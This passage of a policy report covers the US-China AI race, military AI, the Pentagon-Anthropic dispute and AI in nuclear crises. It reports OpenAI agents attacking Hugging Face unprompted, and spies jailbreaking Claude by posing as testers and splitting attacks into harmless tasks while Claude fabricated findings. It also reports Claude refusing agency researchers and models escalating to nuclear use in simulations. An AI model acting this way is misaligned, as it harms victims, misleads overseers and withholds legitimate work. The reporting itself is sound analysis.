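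Trump's own position shifted a little in November. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The next day he announced that he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, would establish "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

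The two positions are compatible, because a rule that binds both countries does not give China the advantage that Trump fears from a purely American one. But his remarks change nothing for American companies until the guardrails are defined.

### China's rules

Chinese companies face comparable restrictions, which weakens the case against American rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. They have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and China also has rules for services that imitate human conversation and companionship. American federal law does not require developers to register a model before releasing it.

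These Chinese rules mostly govern what AI services tell or show the public, and much of their purpose is political control. They do not limit how powerful a model may be. The claim that Chinese companies are unregulated is false, but the rules are poor evidence that China would match an American slowdown.

The fear of falling behind has weakened Chinese rules too. The draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve it, and exempted systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public. Drawing on research by Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, Baker and colleagues write that Beijing retreated from stricter safety proposals amid discussion that "[f]ailing to develop is the greatest threat to security".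 The research shows that this idea was circulating as the rules softened, but not that it caused any particular change.

### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, judging whether someone should get credit, and operating medical devices. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

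Concern about competitiveness explains part of the delay. The European Commission proposed it in a package meant to reduce the cost of regulation, after large European companies had lobbied for a pause. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, so some postponement would have been reasonable even if Europe had no foreign competitors.

A race to build frontier models explains much less of the postponement, because the postponed duties fall mainly on businesses that supply or use AI for particular purposes. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. European governments worried about the cost of doing business and dependence on foreign technology, while Washington fears that a rival will be first to build a decisive system.

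### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies face the same problem as governments. Baker and colleagues list AI companies that fell short of promises to invest in safety, rushed out products, or published safety frameworks that contained no real commitments.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, the company no longer commits to pausing.

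This change is reasonable in part because a careful company that stops alone may lose customers and influence, while a less careful one reaches the same capabilities a few months later. But the condition releases Anthropic from its promise in a close race, when the race models predict that competitors will take the greatest risks. If every company adopted the same policy, none would have to pause unless it was well ahead.

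A promise to pause if others also pause could reassure competitors who would all prefer to slow down, as in the stag hunt, and it would not require anyone to be in the lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, moved toward such a promise in September, when he told employees that the company was considering slowing down and hoped its rivals would too, according to The Straits Times.

### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

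On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his view had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Amodei warned that more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months.

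He did not ask for a complete halt. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether a company follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
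3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei prefers regulation to voluntary limits because it would bind even companies that refuse to cooperate. He also proposes voluntary measures because legislation is slow.

In the essay, Amodei also argues that democracies can delay their progress by no more than their lead over China before Chinese projects that have not slowed down overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks governments to protect it by not selling China advanced chips and by acting against chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

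Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead is roughly seven to nine months. By his own reasoning, the United States could not safely take the time he wants unless its lead grew or China slowed down too.

Qian raises a broader concern, that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. People in Washington told her that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could comfortably slow down, but nobody could tell her how far. Her objection applies better to the mood in Washington than to Amodei's rule, which permits some delay with any lead at all. But he also wants the largest possible lead, so there is no natural point at which he would stop trying to extend it.

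### Chinese objections

China's foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

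Chinese researchers made more specific objections in the state-run Global Times. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and is no longer an ordinary business.

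A state newspaper has an obvious interest in publishing these views, but Xiang raises a real difficulty. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American think tank, asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. Washington could offer to relax the restrictions in return for Chinese restraint, but that would reduce the lead Amodei wants to preserve. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks, so Beijing does not reject AI safety itself.

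### What different rules cost

Slowing American companies may shrink their lead less than Sacks's remark suggests, because Chinese companies build on American progress. They copy successful techniques, buy training data cheaply once it is no longer new, and distil American models. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets China close about half of that gap.

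ChinaTalk uses the estimate to compare two policies. Limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, would slow development directly and use up a substantial part of the American lead, though probably not all of it. If American companies instead had to test finished models for six months longer before release, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from the American models. The American companies would lose revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors, and could keep developing more powerful models in the meantime.

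There is little evidence for the distillation estimate, and the effect may be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. Two parts of Amodei's plan are therefore in tension, because blocking distillation lengthens the American lead but also means that an American slowdown would slow China less.

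Other safety rules may help a country compete. The clearest case is strong security for model weights. It takes money and can slow researchers down, but without it a country may lose its lead to theft, however fast it moves. Incident reports can warn other companies about a fault before it affects their own systems. Testing can find such faults before customers do, though it takes staff time and sometimes delays a release.

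There are few estimates of what these measures cost, and Astral Codex Ten's figure of 1 or 2 per cent is one writer's rough calculation. Wang and Bequelin argue that rules on testing and incident reporting could speed up adoption by making AI more trustworthy. That is plausible for hospitals and police forces, which have to answer for mistakes. The effect may be much smaller among consumers, who were already using chatbots in huge numbers before most of these rules existed.

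## How armed forces use AI and where misuse arises

Armed forces feel the same pressure to keep up with rivals as lawmakers and companies do. They use AI to sort intelligence, plan operations, steer drones and break into computer networks, and many of these uses are lawful. Military misuse takes five main forms:

- unlawful attack, when AI helps forces strike civilians or cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain
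- reliance on unreliable output, such as bombing a house because software misidentified someone living there
- repression, for example monitoring a whole population to find a government's critics
- covert operations, meaning secret cyberattacks or propaganda that hides who produced it
- transfer, when a state passes AI weapons or tools to a government or armed group likely to misuse them.

People disagree about where misuse begins. International law has no general ban on espionage, so a government may regard its own hacking as ordinary intelligence work and a rival's as an attack. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, even accurate ones, whereas American policy allows such weapons under certain conditions. People also disagree about whether a lawful use can still be misuse, which became the central issue between the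 Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026.

### From sensor data to a strike

Armies organise targeting in different ways, but a planned strike usually goes through something like the following steps, which soldiers call the kill chain.

| Step | What AI can do | Where a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data from drones, satellites and intercepted calls | Sort footage, translate speech | An analyst can reject a poor source |
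| Identify what or whom the data show | Label a vehicle, or score how closely a person resembles known fighters | An analyst can check the raw intelligence |
| Propose targets | Rank them and compile a list | An officer can remove a name |
| Plan the attack | Suggest a weapon and a time, estimate how many civilians are nearby | A planner or lawyer can object |
| Approve it | Summarise the case for the commander | The commander can refuse |
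| Carry it out | Steer the weapon, or choose the target | An operator can abort, if the weapon still has a radio link |
| Assess the result | Compare images from before and after | An analyst can report a mistake before the next strike |

International humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, applies throughout. Forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains.

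A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to the people who formally decide, and it can help with every step before they give approval. With an autonomous weapon, the last human decision may be to switch it on, and the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI; some warships have long carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person flies them and chooses the target.

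If an officer approves every recommendation without examining it, the software has in effect chosen the target. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition of an autonomous weapon.

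### Lavender and the Gospel

The most disputed case of AI targeting comes from Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (2024), a +972 Magazine investigation based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, described software of the same name that marked people as suspected militants. The magazine had earlier reported on the Gospel, or Habsora, which proposes buildings to bomb. The Conversation describes a third system from the investigation, "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the army when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families.

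Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. According to Fortune (2024), the list of potential targets at one point included as many as 37,000 people, and the system's data included some civil defence workers. These programs support targeting but do not fire weapons, and should not be confused with autonomous weapons, as the Romanian outlet Prompt Media (2026) points out.

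The most serious allegation is about human review. Longreads (2024) quotes a passage from the investigation in which one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. Officers knew the system made mistakes in about 10 per cent of cases.

Israel's army replied that the software's output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The army also denied using AI to predict who is a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. However, Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. A person may have formally approved every strike, as the army maintains, and some approvals may still have taken 20 seconds.

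The reported figures can show why brief review may fail. This is only arithmetic on contested press figures:

- Wrong identifications per 1,000 names: 1,000 × 0.10 = 100
- Review time per 1,000 names: 1,000 × 20 seconds = 20,000 seconds, or about 5.6 hours

One officer could therefore approve 1,000 names in a working day, including about 100 mistakes. Spending ten minutes on each name would take about 21 eight-hour days. But the extra time helps only if the officer checks for the kinds of mistakes the software makes. Confirming that a target is male catches a mistake only when the software has marked a woman, so if all 100 wrongly identified people were men, this check would miss every one.

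The calculation assumes that the 10 per cent is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly. The figure could instead mean the share of non-militants whom Lavender marked, but in a territory of about two million people that would give a list of roughly 200,000, far more than the reported 37,000. The calculation also does not show how many people died, since the army may not have attacked everyone on the list, and bombing a home can kill a whole family.

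### Drones in Ukraine

Drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Human pilots fly most small attack drones over a video link, which jamming can cut just before the drone reaches its target.

Ukraine and Russia have both responded to jamming by fitting some drones with terminal guidance. The operator picks a target on the screen, and software follows its shape and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the link. A person still chooses the target, so the drone is not a fully autonomous weapon. But once the link is lost, nobody can call the drone off, even if a civilian walks into view or the software starts following the wrong vehicle.

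There is good evidence that both sides use this kind of guidance, since manufacturers advertise it and recovered drones contain the hardware. It is harder to confirm claims that either side uses drones that find and choose their own targets. Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The same camera and processor could also be used either for this guidance or for finding and choosing targets, depending on the drone's software.

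### Language models in the American and Chinese forces

The US military buys language models from the same companies that sell them to the public. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. A year later it was one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models.

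Al Jazeera reporting cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* connects Claude with the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. A CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) connects it with the 2026 war against Iran. Both reports are weak evidence of misuse because neither explains what Claude did, and a model that summarises documents for a planner carries much less risk than one that proposes targets.

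Chinese military units and research institutes have invited bids for systems built on domestic language models, including DeepSeek's. These tenders are good evidence of what the units and institutes want, but they don't show that the systems work or have been used in operations. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, so any conditions their developers set on military use are hard to enforce, in China or elsewhere.

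### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail how spies used one of the company's products. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they broke into a handful of them.

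The hackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then scanned networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

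Human operators chose the targets and decided when to begin an attack, which stolen passwords to use and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. The operators had reason to check carefully because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

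Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude, so its account of their methods is first-hand. The attribution to China is harder to assess because the company's report gives no evidence for it that outsiders could check. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence and has an interest in presenting the campaign as a turning point. Even if the attribution is right, "state-sponsored" need not mean that China's armed forces ran the operation.

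### National policies

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The common definition of such weapons comes from that first version. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. When the first version came out, the Federation of American Scientists noted that failures can come from human error, coding mistakes, lost communications or enemy hacking.

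The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. An official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive does not ban any particular weapon. It also does not require a person to approve each attack. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, quotes the Pentagon as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is true only if switching a weapon on counts as being in the loop. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and that this can lead to dangerous oversights.

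On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, which quotes the order. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The Pentagon has also revealed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

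Good rules also need people to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects how they followed the six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. It published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps, but four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten positions. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the survey is a rare look inside such programmes.

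China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It defines these weapons very narrowly, for example as ones that nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control. At treaty talks in Geneva in November 2026, Russia and the United States reportedly opposed immediate negotiations on binding rules.

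### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit how armed forces use its AI. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger American soldiers and civilians. It considered mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

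In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, drawing on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems.

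Hegseth had made two decisions under different laws, and Anthropic challenged both. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but Lin found that it could not punish the company more widely for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

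On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other decision. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the results differed. Lin interpreted the statute in her case as requiring a hostile motive, which Anthropic did not have. The Washington majority held that the other statute required only a reasonable concern about risk, while the dissenting judge thought it also required malice.

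The government cited as evidence of risk that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during combat. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The court still found the risk sufficient because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates.

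In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both base their case on reliability, but Anthropic thinks Claude might attack the wrong target if nobody supervises it, while the Pentagon worries that Claude might refuse a lawful order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes Anthropic's limits as much broader than the company does. He told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, whereas the court described only the two prohibitions. Two narrow prohibitions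 would leave most military work open to Claude, but a ban on battlefield management would not, so how much the limits hinder the Pentagon depends partly on whose description is right.

### Whether rivalry weakens the limits

Competition with China and the lessons of Ukraine both push Washington to move quickly. In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". The Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Congress must approve a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no legislation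 passes. Vincent reports interim deadlines for guidance, career paths, legal powers and choosing a commander, but none for testing.

Rivalry is also a reason to respect a supplier's limits. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, told the appeals court that its ruling could cut the government off from advanced AI while it competes with China. They pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Anthropic's Mythos model for cybersecurity. In their filing, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also warned that companies would stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded. The argument about losing access is strongest when the excluded company offers something its competitors don't, since the Pentagon has plenty of other suppliers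 for ordinary work.

Reliable control can be a military advantage, because a weapon that attacks its own side or wastes ammunition on decoys is less effective, and a commander who cannot predict what it will do may not dare to use it. Ramos (2026) supports this from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In Afghanistan in 2009, he led a platoon of US Army Rangers whose radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gun team all appeared to confirm an enemy position. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the information, but that in close ground combat it should only inform the decision to kill, never make it. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where conditions are less confusing.

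His story also shows that human judgment can fail even when the person has every advantage, so it is clearer evidence for better checking than for keeping the decision with a person. Still, a state that benefits from reliable control has a reason to work on it whatever its rivals do, so in the race models' terms it doesn't need assurance that they are being careful too.

Tighter control over AI weapons does not always give an army an advantage, because control and performance can conflict. When jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs a person's final approval may miss, while one that finishes the attack by itself may hit. An army that is losing ground may also prefer a weapon that works most of the time now to a safer one next year. Military advantage also gives a government no reason to avoid mass surveillance at home, or to protect civilians when harming them does not weaken its own position.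 Restraint in these cases depends on courts, legislatures and suppliers willing to refuse, or on agreements that also bind rivals.

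## AI in crises and in nuclear command

An army that gives up human control to gain speed takes its greatest risk in a crisis between nuclear powers, when a mistake could kill millions of people within an hour. As far as outsiders know, no state lets AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. But AI could still contribute to a nuclear war by shortening the time leaders have to decide, producing a false warning, doing something that a rival mistakes for a deliberate attack, or making a state fear that its nuclear forces would not survive a first strike.

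### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors and networks through which a state detects an attack and orders a response. The details vary by country and are often secret, but the sequence has four main steps.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do without deciding | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Separate a missile's heat from the background | A harmless signal looks like a missile |
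| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Compare sensors, estimate where the missile is heading | Officers see a confident score and miss the contrary evidence |
| Decision | The leader chooses whether and how to respond | Summarise the situation, list options | The list leaves out waiting |
| Transmission | Orders reach the forces, which check that they are genuine | Find a working radio link, detect intruders | A fault blocks or delays an order |

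Early-warning systems are already partly automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) argues that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information.

Experts disagree about how far AI already influences nuclear decisions. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology in California told the New York Times that AI systems now shape all the information behind a launch decision, according to Al Bayan's Arabic summary of the newspaper's investigation, *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work on cybersecurity. Reiner's "all" is probably too strong, but intelligence that AI has sorted for other purposes could still reach a president during a nuclear crisis. Outsiders cannot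 settle the matter because, as Mennesson and Harjani (2025) point out in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, both Washington and Beijing are secretive about AI's role in nuclear command.

### The 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

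The system failed at the warning step, and Petrov caught the error at the assessment step. An AI model trained on years of satellite images might have helped him by recognising the reflections. But if a program had combined the satellite and radar data into one score, he might not have noticed that they disagreed, and so might have lost his grounds for doubt. Developers would also have to train such a program on simulated attacks, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, and the simulations would reflect their assumptions about how a war would begin.

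A false alarm from AI would start a war only if other safeguards also failed. Officers would have to believe the alarm, other sensors would have to fail to contradict it in time, and leaders would have to be willing to fire before a warhead landed. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which might lead officers to believe the alarm. Even if Petrov had passed on the false alarm in 1983, his superiors could still have rejected it.

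These conditions suggest some remedies. A state can keep its satellite and radar warnings separate, so that one faulty model cannot corrupt both. It can show officers the raw data and include false alarms in their training. It can also refuse to launch on warning alone.

### Less time to decide

Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences have suggested that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Lautier stresses in *IA et nucléaire* that this is a scenario and that nobody has demonstrated such a capability.

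A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, though one fired from a nearby submarine may take much less. AI does not shorten these flight times, so if software confirms an attack in two minutes instead of six, the leader of the country under attack has four more minutes to think.

AI could still leave leaders with less time if an attacker used it to prepare a strike so fast that there were few early signs. Leaders might also hurry because they expected the other side to hurry. In both cases, they would hurry only if they believed they could lose their weapons or their ability to give orders by waiting. Forces that can survive an attack remove much of this pressure. Governments could also require officers to use any time AI saves to check the warning.

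More information may not help leaders use the time well. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could overwhelm leaders with information, amplify their blind spots and speed up escalation.

### Accidents that look like attacks

An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a hacker's control. The country it harmed might not know whether a rival government had ordered the attack, and might have only minutes to decide, according to experts quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes it plausible that a system would exceed its orders. For this to cause a war, the system would also have to damage something the harmed country considered vital, and that country would have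 to respond before it received or believed an explanation.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants an explicit ban on AI attacking nuclear command by itself. He also calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two governments could otherwise use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has officially endorsed these proposals.

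Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One precedent is the centres that the United States and Russia run around the clock to reduce nuclear risks. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure the Kremlin that their heightened defences were not aimed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. A hotline may work less well for a cyberattack, because a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Sharing technical records would make a government's explanation more believable, but could reveal how its systems work.

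### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios, but those models are now out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer experiment in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

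In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could depart from what they had announced. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the model affected was told.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
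|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, and strategic weapons for use against an enemy's homeland. The percentages are consistent with 14 results per model, counting both sides of the game each model played against itself, so 7 per cent represents a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

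Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 per cent of the scenarios. In Payne's study, that figure is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, including alerts and posturing, not the rate at which they used nuclear weapons.

The models rarely backed down. None of them used any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

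Deadlines seemed to greatly increase the use of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a nuclear campaign it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack. An accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

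Payne's games had no human players to compare the models with. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly influenced by how the scenario was framed.

A model might not behave the same way in government. Payne's models played leaders, whereas officials would be more likely to ask a model to summarize intelligence or suggest options. The game had winners, and a model that destroyed a city faced no consequences outside the game. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk, and a different description might have produced different choices.

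The experiment is better evidence about the advice models might give. A model that never considers a concession when it is losing could leave concessions off a list of options for a real leader. An army could test for this by giving a model crisis scenarios in which experts agree that backing down is best, and changing the wording to see whether its advice stays the same.

### Whether nuclear forces can stay hidden

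Nuclear deterrence depends on a state having enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate and make the attacker regret it. Russia and China put some missiles on mobile launchers, and both countries and the United States put some on submarines, because this makes the missiles harder for an enemy to find and destroy.

Some Chinese researchers fear that American AI could combine data from satellites, radars and other sensors to find and track China's missiles, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, reported by Al Bayan. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed. The American "left-of-launch" strategy adds to the concern. It aims to disable or destroy missiles before an enemy can fire them, for instance by cutting their links to command through cyber operations (Jiang, 2026).

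AI could help most with finding mobile launchers on land. Satellites and drones collect more images than analysts can examine, and software can search them for a launcher or for signs that one has left its base. The attacker would then have to keep tracking the launcher despite cloud, tunnels and decoys, or have weapons close by, because at 50 kilometres an hour it could be 25 kilometres away by the time a missile arrived from another continent.

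The attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the launchers. Suppose a country has 100, and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying every launcher would be only about 0.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 100). Even at 99 per cent per launcher, that chance would be about 37 per cent.

This favours the defender, but two things could help the attacker. Missile defences might stop the few missiles that survived, which is one reason America's planned Golden Dome system matters. The launchers' chances of survival may also not be independent, since a cyberattack on China's command network could disable many at once.

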